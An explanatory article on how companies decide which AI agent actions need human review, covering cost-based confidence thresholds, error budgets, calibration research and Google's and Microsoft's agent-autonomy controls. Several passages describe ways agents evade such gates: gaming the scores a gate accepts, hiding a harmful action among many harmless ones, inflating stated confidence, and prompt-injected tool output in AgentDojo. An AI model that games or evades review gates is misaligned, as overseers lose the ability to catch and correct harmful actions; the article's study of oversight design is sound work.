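# Error budgets and confidence thresholds for deciding which AI agent actions need review

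## What a gate decides and how its errors are counted

Error budgets and confidence thresholds are two ways of deciding which of an AI agent's actions need review before they take effect. An AI agent is an AI system, today usually a large language model, with tools that let it act, for example by running code, changing a database, sending a message or paying out money. Each use of a tool is a tool call, and most are harmless. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's own model, Claude, to classify 998,481 tool calls sampled from its customers' agents. Only 0.8% looked irreversible, such as an email to a customer. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for approval.

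Suppose a company's agents propose 10,000 actions a day: refunds, emails to customers and changes to customer records. A gate is the rule that determines whether each action is executed at once or escalated, meaning held and passed to a person or a stronger system for a decision. A gate need not be separate software. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) point out in *Act or Escalate?* that every tool call contains an implicit escalation decision, because an agent that goes ahead has chosen not to ask.

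Most gates use a confidence score, a number attached to one proposed action that should rise with the action's chance of being right. The score may come from the agent itself, from a second model or from a statistical model of past cases. Some systems instead use a risk score, which should fall as that chance rises. A score is calibrated when actions scored at 90% turn out right 90% of the time, and likewise for every other value. Calibration alone does not make a score useful. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) notes that a constant score can be perfectly calibrated. If 97% of the company's proposed actions are right, giving every action a score of 97% meets the definition, but the gate can't use that score to tell right actions from wrong ones.

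A company also can't assume that a model's confidence is well calibrated. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on four kinds of recorded human decisions, including loan approvals and hotel cancellations, and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. The model was overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Averages hid some of the miscalibration. GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80% against a true accuracy of 78%, but in individual conditions it ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

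### Two rules for one gate

Under a per-action threshold, the gate executes each action that scores above a fixed cut-off and escalates the rest. An error budget is the number or share of wrong actions the company will accept across all actions over a period. If the agents use it up, the company reduces their autonomy.

A threshold can come from weighing the harm of a mistake against the effort of a review. The error budget comes from site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large computer services running, where engineers set a target for good service (a service-level objective) and treat the permitted shortfall as a budget. In practice the two rules overlap, because a company has to enforce a cap on total errors one action at a time, usually with a threshold. Google's reliability engineers already let the error budget affect decisions about individual actions. *AI in SRE*,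 by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes a scheme in which every action an agent proposes undergoes a risk assessment that takes into account the state of the error budget, active incidents, ongoing deployments and the time of day.

### What counts as one error

Someone has to define a wrong action before errors can be counted. A refund to the wrong customer is plainly an error, but whether a refund of the right sum under the wrong reason code is one may depend on who reads the code later. Google's evaluation scores a proposed fix for an outage as correct only if it matches the exact parameters in the reference record, down to the specific program and version, so a vague suggestion to roll back gets no credit. *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) counts wrong tool choices separately from wrong arguments, and distinguishes invalid decisions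 that the agent can recover from and those that are unsafe or end the task. Lin and colleagues observe that whether a step achieved its local goal may depend on later events, so the correct label is often missing while the agent is still working.

Once the company has settled its definition, the error rate still depends on the unit. The smallest unit in common use is the argument, a value that an agent fills in when it calls a tool, such as the customer, the order or the amount. The next is the action, followed by the run, which is one agent's whole sequence of actions on one task. The largest is the fleet, which is all the agents, runs and actions whose errors the company counts together, for example over a month. Suppose each action has four arguments and each run takes 20 actions. One day, the gate lets through 40 wrong actions, each with one wrong argument.

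| Unit | Total | With an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | 40,000 a day | 40 | 0.1% |
| Action | 10,000 a day | 40 | 0.4% |
| Run, if no two errors share a run | 500 a day | 40 | 8% |
| Run, if errors come ten to a run | 500 a day | 4 | 0.8% |
| Fleet, over 30 such days | 300,000 actions | 1,200 | 0.4%, or a count of 1,200 |

All five rows describe the same agents making the same number of mistakes per day, but a manager who hears "0.1%" will probably set different rules from one who hears "one task in twelve."

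Published systems differ in this way. *CRC-Router* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for chest X-rays that accepts or escalates each of 14 possible findings per image separately, with a 5% cap on errors for each finding. Counting errors per finding is sensible if a different specialist acts on each one. It gives the patient a weak guarantee, because up to 70% of images could contain at least one error if no two errors fell on the same image.

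A gate can keep harmful steps within a 5% cap even if most runs contain a harmful action, a problem that Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *G-CARB*, call a control-unit mismatch. One harmful action in a run of 20 makes only 5% of that run's steps harmful, and the percentage is lower in longer runs. They tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which the text that tools return may carry an attacker's instructions, using 984 recorded runs from each of two mid-sized language models. A gate that capped the per-step rate kept that rate within budget, but the share of runs with harm exceeded the budget. At three of the four settings they display, harm reached 13.3%, 13.3% and 22.5% of runs, the same as with no gate. The per-step gate also saw less of the run's history than the gates that did better, which may account for some of the difference between them, but a per-step rate would understate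 harm per run in any case.

Some harms come from a sequence of actions, with no single wrong action to count. In an example from the same paper, an agent opens a confidential certificate, copies a detail from it into a note and some steps later sends the note to an outsider. Labeling each action separately can miss this leak.

That is a reason to count by run, but a company may not be able to. Anthropic had no reliable way to join separate requests from its customers into sessions, so it analysed single tool calls. It acknowledges that this gives more weight in the sample to deployments that make many calls in sequence, such as software engineering with repeated file edits, than to those that reach their goal in a few calls.

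### Joint error rate and selective risk

When errors are counted per action, they can be divided by the number of proposed actions or the number of executed actions. Suppose the gate executes 8,000 of the day's 10,000 proposed actions, and 40 of the executed actions are wrong. The joint error rate, the share of all proposed actions that are both executed and wrong, is 40 in 10,000, or 0.4%. The selective risk, the share of executed actions that are wrong, is 40 in 8,000, or 0.5%. The difference hardly matters in this case. But if the gate executes only 2,000 actions and 40 are wrong, the joint error rate is still 0.4%, while the selective risk is 2%.

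The link between them is coverage, the share of proposed actions that the gate executes:

joint error rate = selective risk × coverage

A joint rate of 0.4% can therefore mean a selective risk of 0.5% at 80% coverage or 2% at 20% coverage. Selective risk and coverage are the standard pair of measures in research on classifiers that may decline to answer, as in Geifman and El-Yaniv's *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024), Traub, Bungert and colleagues argue that selective risk and the joint rate suit different purposes. Selective risk applies to a patient whose diagnosis the system has already accepted. The joint rate, which they call generalized risk, is the chance that any case entering the system ends in a "silent" failure, an error that the gate lets through. For the company,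 selective risk is the relevant rate for a customer whose refund has just gone out, while the joint rate is more relevant to whoever pays for the mistakes.

A budget fits the joint rate most naturally. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, recommend controlling the joint rate when there is a fixed risk budget, but warn that a procedure may then pass while deploying few but comparatively risky cases. For example, a gate that executed 40 of 10,000 actions a day, all of them wrong, would have a joint error rate of 0.4% and a selective risk of 100%. When only low-risk cases should go through, they recommend controlling the average risk per deployed case instead.

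Bai and Jin also show that if the expected loss per proposed case is at most α, the expected total over m cases is at most αm. For the company, a cap of 0.4% on 300,000 actions a month allows 1,200 errors on average. If the agents' workload doubles, the same cap allows 2,400. A company that can tolerate only 1,200 errors a month has to cap the count or lower the rate cap as the number of actions grows.

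It is easy to promise one rate and control the other. In *CORA*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) describe a gate for agents that operate a mobile phone, with a harm budget that the user sets. Their formula counts a loss when an action is both harmful and executed, and averages it over all proposed actions, which gives the joint rate. But they tell users that a setting of 1% keeps harmful actions to 1% of "autonomous actions", which is selective risk. The two rates are nearly equal if the gate executes almost every proposed action. If it executes only a fifth of them, the formula's 1% limit allows harm in up to 5% of autonomous actions. The word "risk" doesn't identify which rate is meant, because it refers to the joint rate in *CRC-Router* and the selective rate in *REFLEX*.

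In *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) explicitly convert a declared cap on the chance of acting and being wrong into a bound on the error rate among the cases acted on. That bound includes an allowance for misleading calibration data, divided by coverage, the share of cases acted on. The allowance is 3 percentage points in their experiments, which becomes about 4 points at 77% coverage and would become 15 at 20%.

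### What a guarantee is about

Several of these methods come with a mathematical guarantee, which always applies to an average over many cases. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predicted ranges for patients' blood pressure are right 95% of the time over all patients. The ranges could still be wrong for every patient under 25 if they were right often enough for older patients. Similarly, if 500 of the company's daily actions are refunds and all 40 errors fall on refunds, 8% of refunds are wrong while the joint error rate stays at 0.4%.

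Without assumptions about the data, no method can give a useful guarantee for each individual case. Barber and colleagues restate the known result that any method with such a guarantee must, in general, produce infinitely wide ranges. Weaker guarantees also require wider ranges. To guarantee 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least a tenth of the patients, a method can do essentially no better than to guarantee 99.5% coverage overall. These theorems concern predicted ranges, not gates, but a gate that escalates nearly everything is the counterpart of a uselessly wide range.

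The average also covers the past cases the company used to set its gate. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates's *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns that, under such a guarantee, an unusual batch of data can still lead to failure on nearly all future cases. Yu and colleagues likewise warn that individual deployment batches can exceed the budget despite their bound. These guarantees assume that past and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

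A per-action threshold also relies on an average, even though it is applied to one action at a time. A calibrated score of 95% on a refund means that 95 in 100 actions with that score are right. Those actions are a smaller and more similar group than the one a budget covers, so choosing between a budget and a threshold partly means choosing how broad a group to average over. Wang and colleagues' system defines the group explicitly. It computes the score from the 128, 256 or 512 past cases most similar to the new one, and deducts more when those cases are fewer or less similar.

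### Where the choice turns

Both rates above count a mistaken five-dollar refund and a mistakenly deleted account as one error each, even though the harms are unequal. *CASEL* (2026) gives a worked example of three tool calls with the same estimated probability but different consequences. Executing one directly, running another in a sandbox (an isolated environment) and sending the third for approval minimizes expected loss. A gate that uses only uncertainty would treat all three the same way.

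A cut-off can also become wrong when conditions change. One that the company fitted to last spring's refunds may not suit a new returns policy or a new model, and a monthly error count reveals this only after the errors have happened. Long tasks again raise the problem of which unit to use when counting errors, and it is harder here because mistakes within a run often share a cause. An agent, or an attacker who has planted text for it to read, may also learn which scores pass and produce them, or may hide one harmful action among thousands of harmless ones that keep the average harm low.

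The joint error rate and the selective risk count only wrong actions that the gate executes by itself, so neither includes wrong actions that a reviewer approves. Those may become more common when there is too much to review. At one minute per action, the gate that executes 8,000 actions a day leaves about 33 hours of review, or four people's work. The gate that executes 2,000 leaves about 133 hours, or about 17 people's work, and reviewers with a queue that long may start to approve actions without looking at them.

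## Gating each action by its own confidence

To set a per-action threshold, a company can compare two costs. Suppose a review costs c_l, mostly the reviewer's time, and a wrong action costs c_w. If the gate escalates an action, the company pays c_l whether or not the action was right. If the gate executes an action that has probability p of being right, the company pays nothing when it is right and c_w when it is wrong, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_w. Review is the cheaper choice when

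c_l < (1 − p) × c_w, or equivalently p < 1 − c_l/c_w

The threshold is therefore 1 − c_l/c_w. With a review cost c_l of $4 and an error cost c_w of $400, it is 1 − 4/400, or 99%. A refund with a 98% chance of being correct has an expected loss of $8, so the gate escalates it. At 99.5% the expected loss is $2, so the gate executes it. Only the ratio of the two costs matters. A $4 review and a $16 error give a threshold of 75%, while a $4 review and a $4,000 error give 99.9%.

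The rule long predates language models. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, trace the use of uncertainty to catch wrong outputs to a 1957 paper by Chow. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) then described the best rule for a pattern recognition system that may decline to classify an input, which is now called having a reject option. In Lin and colleagues' version, a wrong label costs 1, declining costs λ, and the system should answer only if its most probable label has a probability of at least 1 − λ. Dividing both of the company's costs by $400 gives λ = 0.01 and the same 99% threshold.

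### What the formula assumes

The formula treats p as the true probability, but the gate doesn't need a score that accurate. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of the cut-off the probability falls. If the cut-off is 80%, probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. A score could therefore be wrong over most of its range and still produce the right decisions, provided it is above the cut-off exactly when the true probability is.

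That condition is demanding when the cut-off is 99%. If the company's scores are all three points too high, the gate executes every action whose true chance of being right is 96% or more. At 96% the expected loss is $16, which a $4 review would have avoided. If the scores are one point too low, the gate escalates every action that isn't certain to be right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that, in general, expected cost rises with the size of a constant bias in the score, whether the bias is upward or downward. Such a bias is also slow to detect. Among 100 actions that score 99%, the company should expect one error if the score is right and two if the true figure is 98%. Telling those apart would take something like a thousand checked cases near the cut-off.

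Chow's derivation assumed that the probabilities were fully known. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues later showed that the rule performs poorly when the probability estimates contain significant errors, and proposed several thresholds related to the classes in the data. The company could similarly set one threshold for refunds and another for emails, choosing both from labelled past cases without relying on the formula.

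The formula also counts an escalation as a loss of exactly c_l, which assumes the reviewer is always right. Research on learning to defer, which Lin and colleagues summarize, drops this assumption and has the system hand over a case only when its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the cost of asking. If reviewers get a share q of escalated cases wrong, the threshold becomes 1 − c_l/c_w − q. With q at 2%, it falls from 99% to 97%, because a fallible review is worth less.

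Finally, the formula treats each action as a single decision with known consequences. Lin and colleagues argue that this can fail for agents even when the probability is correct. Two runs may be equally likely to fail, but a short question to the user would fix one, while in the other the agent has already sent the email. They recommend comparing the expected result of stepping in with that of carrying on. Deciding by risk alone gives the same answer only if the benefit of stepping in always rises with the risk.

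### Where an agent's score comes from

Chow's rule suits a classifier, which outputs a probability for every label. An agent proposes a tool call or a piece of code, so the company has to get a confidence score some other way. The usual sources are the agent's stated confidence, its token probabilities, agreement among repeated samples, and a separate model trained to score actions. Researchers often compare scores by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right action scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a score that ranks every right action above every wrong one has an AUROC of 1. AUROC measures only ranking, so a score can have a high AUROC and still be badly calibrated.

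Asking the agent how confident it is takes little compute and works with any model, including one the company can reach only through a provider's interface. The answers are usually too high. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three leading models of early 2026 attempt 100 programming tasks, then asked the same models how likely the finished code was to be correct. GPT-5.2-Codex gave an average estimate of 73%, but only 35% of its solutions worked. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% against an actual 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% against 27%. The estimates were also only slightly better than chance at ranking correct solutions above incorrect ones, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.58.

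*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found the same overconfidence with three ways of prompting for a score. It attributes this to agents' tendency to justify actions they have already committed to. Kaddour and colleagues reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points by telling the models to look for bugs before giving an estimate. For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, estimates fell by about as much on working code as on broken code, so the prompt added no information about which code worked. Rescaling the original estimates gave far better calibration.

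Lin and colleagues compared agents' stated confidence with a simple baseline for predicting a run's success, the number of steps taken so far. On simulated household tasks with a limit of 50 steps, the step count was the better predictor. Qwen3.5-9B's stated chance of success had an AUROC of 0.53, against 0.76 for the step count. For Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 0.29 and 0.77, so its confidence tended to be higher in runs that failed. The step count does well on these tasks because failing runs tend to continue to the limit. On short question-answering runs, where length is less informative, stated confidence from the more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked runs better than the step count, but was much too high.

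Late in the household runs, both models overestimated the chance that the whole task would succeed and underestimated the chance that the current step was correct. At the first wrong step, their average stated confidence in that action was still about 85%. A company that has only checked its agents' forecasts for whole tasks therefore knows little about how accurate their confidence is in a single action, such as issuing a refund.

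Token probabilities take almost no extra computation to obtain when the provider exposes them. A language model generates a tool call one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each, and multiplying these gives a probability for the whole call. Ye and colleagues compared this with other scores on eight open models of up to 12 billion parameters, using a public benchmark of function calls. They excluded calls that could not run, since those can do no damage. On a mixture of task types, the whole-call probability reached an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.72 for the best measure of disagreement among ten samples and 0.68 for the probability the model gave to the word "True" when shown its own call.

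The mixture matters because a company will normally apply one cut-off to many kinds of call, and a score that ranks calls well within each kind can still rank them badly when the kinds are mixed. Even in the best result from that comparison, a wrong call scores above a right one about a quarter of the time. The probabilities also can't be used as p without adjustment. Lin and colleagues note that the training that turns a raw model into an assistant can damage the calibration of its token probabilities.

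Repeated sampling requires only the agent's output. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required searching several documents. On a subset of the questions, agreement among runs predicted failure with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.74 for three models, compared with 0.48 to 0.55 for their stated confidence. Accepting an answer only when three runs agreed raised those models' accuracy from 74–82% for a single run to 87–88%, but left 38–46% of the questions unanswered. Accuracy barely changed for the fourth model, Gemini 3 Pro.

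Those figures are far from 99%. In between 5.5% and 10% of the tasks, the agent behaved consistently but gave a wrong answer, and checking for agreement cannot catch those errors. Sampling is also awkward for agents that act because, as Lin and colleagues point out, repeating a run that sends a message or deletes a file changes the starting conditions for the next run. The company can resample the proposed action without executing it, but it then has to decide what counts as agreement, because two different database queries may return the same records.

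One kind of scorer trained on past cases is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Probes take little enough compute to run at every step, but they require access to the model's internals, and Lin and colleagues found no study of whether a probe trained on factual questions also works for an agent's actions. A simpler option is to recalibrate an existing score by mapping each value to its past success rate. In Lin and colleagues' tests, this improved calibration with as few as 25 labelled runs but did not improve ranking.

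Recalibration can produce the calibrated but useless constant score described earlier. On Llama-3.1-8B's household runs, it cut the calibration error (the average gap between score and success rate) from 0.65 to less than 0.001 by changing nearly every score to the average success rate of 11%. The resulting AUROC was 0.50, which means the scores distinguished successes from failures no better than chance.

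Training can also target the accuracy of the agent's stated confidence. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) gave an agent a reward of 1 − (c − Y)² at each step, where c is its stated confidence and Y is 1 if the run eventually succeeded and 0 if it failed. If the true chance of success is p, the expected reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)², which is highest when c equals p. Exaggerating its confidence therefore lowers the agent's expected reward, though it may benefit an agent that is rewarded for getting its actions past a gate.

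In three simulated environments, training on recorded runs raised the AUROC of a 7-billion-parameter model's confidence from between 0.46 and 0.58 to between 0.68 and 0.85. In a separate experiment, training on live household tasks cut its calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12. Part of the gain on recorded runs came from position in the run. A predictor that used only step number and output length had AUROCs of 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80. After Hathidara controlled for both variables, the trained confidence still had AUROCs of 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, up from roughly chance before training. The trained agent was better at recognizing tasks it would fail than at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task.

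Such a score predicts whether a run will succeed, which is different from the p in the cost formula. A gate that used it could escalate a harmless search because the task is hard, or allow a mistaken refund without review because the task is easy.

### How models apply the rule when left to themselves

Many agents have no separate gate, so the model itself decides when to ask. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how closely such decisions follow the cost formula. They used eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families, and records of human decisions about loans, hotel bookings, toxic comments and film preferences. In each trial, the model predicted what the person had decided, then chose whether to implement its prediction or escalate. The prompt usually included the accuracy of a simple statistical rule on similar cases, for example that 91% of applicants with a high credit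 score had been approved. By varying that accuracy, the researchers could find the level at which a model escalated half the time, which they call its implicit threshold.

The thresholds ranged from about 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold above 100% means the fitted line stays above half even when the stated accuracy is perfect. Neither model size nor family predicted the threshold. GPT-5-nano's was 91%, 38 points higher than that of the larger GPT-5-mini, while the larger Qwen3.5 model's was 25 points higher than the smaller one's.

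The cost formula also gives the error cost at which each threshold is right. A threshold of 53% is right when an error costs about twice as much as a review, or about $8.50 if a review costs $4. At the same review cost, a threshold of 91% is right when an error costs about $44. Both amounts are far below the company's $400. The prompts in this part of the experiment gave no costs, so the models could not have worked out a correct threshold, but a company that lets its agent decide without stating costs gets one of these defaults.

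The models were also miscalibrated. GPT-5-mini underestimated its accuracy most on loans and overestimated it most on toxic comments, so a single confidence cut-off would send reviewers loans it could handle and let through comments it had misjudged. A model's confidence also did not predict how often it escalated. Mixtral 8x7B estimated its own accuracy at 97%, the highest estimate of the eight models, but still escalated most of the time.

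DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as an escalation, which makes 75% the right confidence threshold. They counted how often each model made the better choice under that weighting.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
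| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs barely helped Qwen3.5-9B unless it could also reason at length before deciding. Even with the best combination, GPT-5-mini still made the higher-cost choice in about one case in eight.

Fine-tuning (further training on examples) did much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that took the accuracy from the prompt, multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio and compared the result with the cost of escalating. The trained model then chose correctly in 98% to 100% of cases, including on film preferences, which it had not seen in training. When the researchers removed the accuracy from the prompt, the model made up a figure, typically between 75% and 85%, and about 84% of its decisions were correct. At the cost ratio of four, where the exact figure matters most, only 48% to 68% were correct.

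The training taught the model to do the arithmetic but didn't make it better at judging its own accuracy. A company doesn't need a language model for the arithmetic, since ordinary code can compare a score with a 99% threshold. The experiment also tested only yes-or-no predictions, while an agent issuing a refund can get the customer, the order or the amount wrong, or be wrong to issue a refund at all.

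### When the choice of score changes the decision

In one setting, the choice of cut-off mattered more than the choice of score. Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026), in *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, studied classifiers that recognize human activities from video or body sensors. A robot can then either act on the result or fall back on a safe default. They compared seven uncertainty measures. Four were simple functions of the classifier's output probabilities, two came from running the network 30 times with random parts switched off, and one combined three separately trained networks.

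The seven confidence measures led to nearly the same decisions when their cut-offs were set so that the robot acted equally often under each. On a set of first-person videos where the classifier was right 63.5% of the time, the other six led to the same decision as the simplest measure in at least 97.8% of cases. Moving the cut-off had a far larger effect. Acting only on the most confident tenth of predictions cut the error rate from 36.5% to 19.9%, while replacing one simple measure with another changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. In a basic navigation simulation, letting the robot act more often raised its collision rate from 7% to 35%.

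None of the uncertainty measures ranked errors reliably until the classifier was accurate enough. Gaus and colleagues found the required accuracy by training on smaller and larger portions of the data. It was about 33% on one dataset, 58% on another and 70% on the third, so a company can't assume that the threshold for one task applies to another.

This result probably does not extend to the choice between an agent's stated confidence and agreement among its runs. In Mehta's experiment, those two scores were nearly unrelated, and one predicted failure much better. The seven measures all summarize the predictions of one classifier design trained on the same data, so their agreement is unsurprising. The finding about them is more relevant to a company choosing, for example, between two formulas for combining token probabilities. That company's time is better spent on the cut-off.

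The robot videos also show that there may be no cut-off that achieves the target error rate. If a fifth of even the most confident predictions are wrong, no cut-off near that confidence level will bring the error rate down to 1%, and a gate that uses the company's costs should escalate almost everything.

Confidence thresholds can also miss unfamiliar cases. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish rejecting an input because it is ambiguous from rejecting it because it is unlike anything in the training data. Confidence scores mainly address ambiguity. When Gaus and colleagues withheld some activities from training, the classifier for the first-person videos gave the unseen activities a higher average top probability (74%) than the familiar ones (66%). It matched each new activity to the most similar one from its training. For the company,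 a new type of refund request could likewise pass a 99% threshold because it resembles an old one. To catch such cases, Hendrickx and colleagues describe a separate filter that checks how similar each input is to past data before the main model handles it.

### Total errors under a fixed cut-off

Suppose the company has a calibrated score and perfect reviewers. The gate then makes the choice with the lowest expected cost for every action. It also limits the error rate indirectly, because each executed action has at most a 1% chance of being wrong. The expected selective risk is therefore also at most 1%. That limit comes from the ratio of $4 to $400, not from a decision by the company about how much error it could tolerate.

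The rule doesn't limit the total number of errors, which depends on how many actions pass and how far above the cut-off they score. If all 10,000 of a day's actions have a 99.2% chance of being right, the gate executes every one, and the company should expect 80 errors a day, or 2,400 over 30 days. If they all have a 99.9% chance, it should expect 300 over 30 days. The gate has followed the rule in both cases, and the expected number of errors doubles if the workload doubles. The rule doesn't limit reviews either. If every action's chance of being right falls to 98.9%, the gate escalates all 10,000, and the company pays $40,000 a day to avoid errors with an expected cost of $44,000.

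With a calibrated score, the company can at least calculate the expected number of errors by summing 1 − p over the actions it executes. But the gate judges each action separately, so it applies the same cut-off after the month's two-thousandth error as after its first.

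## Capping errors with a reliability budget

An error budget depends on the running total of errors, unlike a fixed cut-off. To set one, site reliability engineers choose an indicator, which is a measurement that classes each event as good or bad. They then set a service-level objective, the percentage of events that should be good over a given period. The remaining percentage is the error budget. They also write a policy specifying what must stop if the budget runs out.

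*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a sample document on Google's site reliability website, applies an error budget to an online game. With 1,000,000 requests in four weeks and an objective of 99.9%, the budget is 1,000 failed requests. A budget can also be measured in time. *Engineering Error Budgets*, from the code-hosting company GitLab, sets a target of 99.95% availability, which leaves about 20 minutes of downtime every 28 days.

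For the company whose agents propose 10,000 actions a day, the budget can cap the joint error rate. An objective of 99.9% then allows 10 errors a day, or 280 over 28 days.

### How fast the budget runs out

Engineers track spending with the burn rate:

burn rate = observed error rate / (1 − objective)

At a burn rate of 1, the errors use up exactly the whole budget over the period. These are the company's figures, starting from an unspent budget:

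| Error rate | Burn rate | Errors a day | Budget lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 10 | 28 days |
| 0.2% | 2 | 20 | 14 days |
| 1% | 10 | 100 | 2.8 days |

If a faulty update raises the error rate to 1%, the budget runs out in 2.8 days. Each day the fault goes unnoticed uses up 100 errors, more than a third of the 28-day allowance.

Thurgood's policy counts errors over the preceding four weeks, so the company would rarely start with a full budget. If its agents had been making five errors a day, only 140 of the 280 allowed errors would remain, and the same update would use them up in about a day and a half.

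Microsoft's *Agent SRE*, a software package that applies these methods to AI agents, includes a sample configuration that sends an alert at a burn rate of 2 and pages an engineer at 10. The company's agents propose about 417 actions an hour, so a single error in an hour is a burn rate of 2.4, and the alerts need a longer window. Over a day, a burn rate of 2 means 20 errors. Agents that were just meeting the objective would make that many by chance on only about one day in 290, though more often if errors arrive in clusters.

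### What stops when it does

While the game in Thurgood's example meets its objective, the team can release new versions as usual. Once errors over the preceding four weeks exceed the budget, the team halts all changes except security fixes and repairs of the most urgent problems until the game is back within its objective. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the four-week budget, the team must review what went wrong in a postmortem and commit to at least one top-priority task that addresses the root cause. If one class of outage uses more than 20% of the budget over a quarter, fixing it becomes a top priority in the next quarter's plan. The chief technology officer settles disagreements about the budget calculation or the team's response.

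For the company, 20% of the budget is 56 errors. At a 1% error rate, the agents would make that many in about 13 hours, and one misread refund rule could cause all of them.

The policy gives a team permission to work only on reliability when the data justify it, and Thurgood stresses that it is not a punishment. GitLab quotes Google's engineers as saying that a budget "removes the politics from negotiations" between those who run a service and those who want to change it. Some negotiation remains at GitLab, where teams can apply for exceptions. One team has a temporary target of 99.79%, which allows about 85 minutes of downtime instead of 20.

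This policy doesn't carry over directly to agents, because it stops changes to the service but leaves the service running. That works for the game, since changes cause roughly 70% of the outages and players can keep playing during a freeze. If the company froze changes to its agents' models, instructions and tools, the agents would still make wrong refunds if the fault was already live or customers had started making a new kind of request. An agent budget therefore has to restrict what the agents do.

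Reviewing every action until the four-week error count falls back within budget is expensive. Suppose the company starts with its full budget of 280 errors and notices the faulty update a day after the budget runs out, when the agents have made 380 errors. It then sends every action to a reviewer. The count falls back to 280 only when the first day's 100 errors are more than 28 days old, which takes about 25 days even if an engineer fixes the fault within an hour. At $4 a review and 10,000 actions a day, the reviews cost about $1 million. A workable policy would probably restrict only the kind of action that failed, or restore autonomy once reviewers had found enough correct proposals in a row.

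### Google's and Microsoft's schemes for agents

Google's risk check on each proposed action appears to use the error budget of the service the agent is acting on, since Papapanagiotou and colleagues list it as part of the "production context". An agent may therefore need approval because the service has little room left for failure, even if the agent caused none of the earlier errors. In their example of how context matters, diverting traffic away from a group of machines might be low-risk on a normal day but high-risk at a regional peak.

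A nearly empty budget can also be a reason to act quickly. Google's agents are meant to end outages, and an outage keeps using up the budget while an agent waits for approval. With an allowance like GitLab's, a ten-minute wait during a total outage would use half of the four-week budget.

Google grants agents autonomy in levels, from L0, where people do everything, to L4, where an agent manages an entire incident. At L2, the agent investigates and prepares a fix, but a person must approve it. At L3, it carries out certain well-defined fixes without approval. To move up from L2, an agent must show sustained, statistically significant success when its answers are compared with ones that human experts have verified. Google's incident-response agent currently works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents.

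The control software automatically downgrades an agent's L3 request to L2 and sends it to an engineer if it finds a high risk score or unusual conditions. Engineers also have a "red button" that can pause all agent actions in progress or revoke L3 permissions across the fleet. Separate action rate limits stop an agent stuck in a loop.

Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) announced free software that ties budgets to autonomy more directly. The toolkit automatically restricts an agent if more than 1% of its actions violate policy, and lifts the restriction when the agent recovers, according to *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), a post on a Microsoft engineering blog. The toolkit also gives each agent a trust score from 0 to 1,000. An agent that scores below 400, as new agents do, can only read data and run in a sandbox. At 400 it gets standard tools, and at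 900 it can change the policies. The score falls over time unless the agent keeps earning trust.

The 1% limit would allow the agents 100 violations a day, ten times the company's budget of 10 errors. The limit and the budget also measure different things. A refund to the wrong customer is an error even if it breaks no written policy, and an attempted violation may do no harm if the toolkit blocks it.

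In the toolkit's *Agent SRE* package, an exhausted budget trips a circuit breaker, which cuts off an agent after too many failures. A circuit breaker normally lets a few requests through later to test whether the agent has recovered. The package can also release a new version of an agent in stages and withdraw it automatically if the burn rate exceeds 5 or the agent violates any policy. The sample schedule first runs the new version in a preview mode, then gives it 5% of real traffic for two hours and 25% for four hours.

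That schedule suits a busier service than the company's. Two hours at 5% would cover only about 42 of its actions, and a new version that got 1% of actions wrong would have a 66% chance of making no errors in that stage. The four hours at 25% would cover about 417 actions and produce about four errors at the same rate, but the automatic withdrawal works only if something records them as errors.

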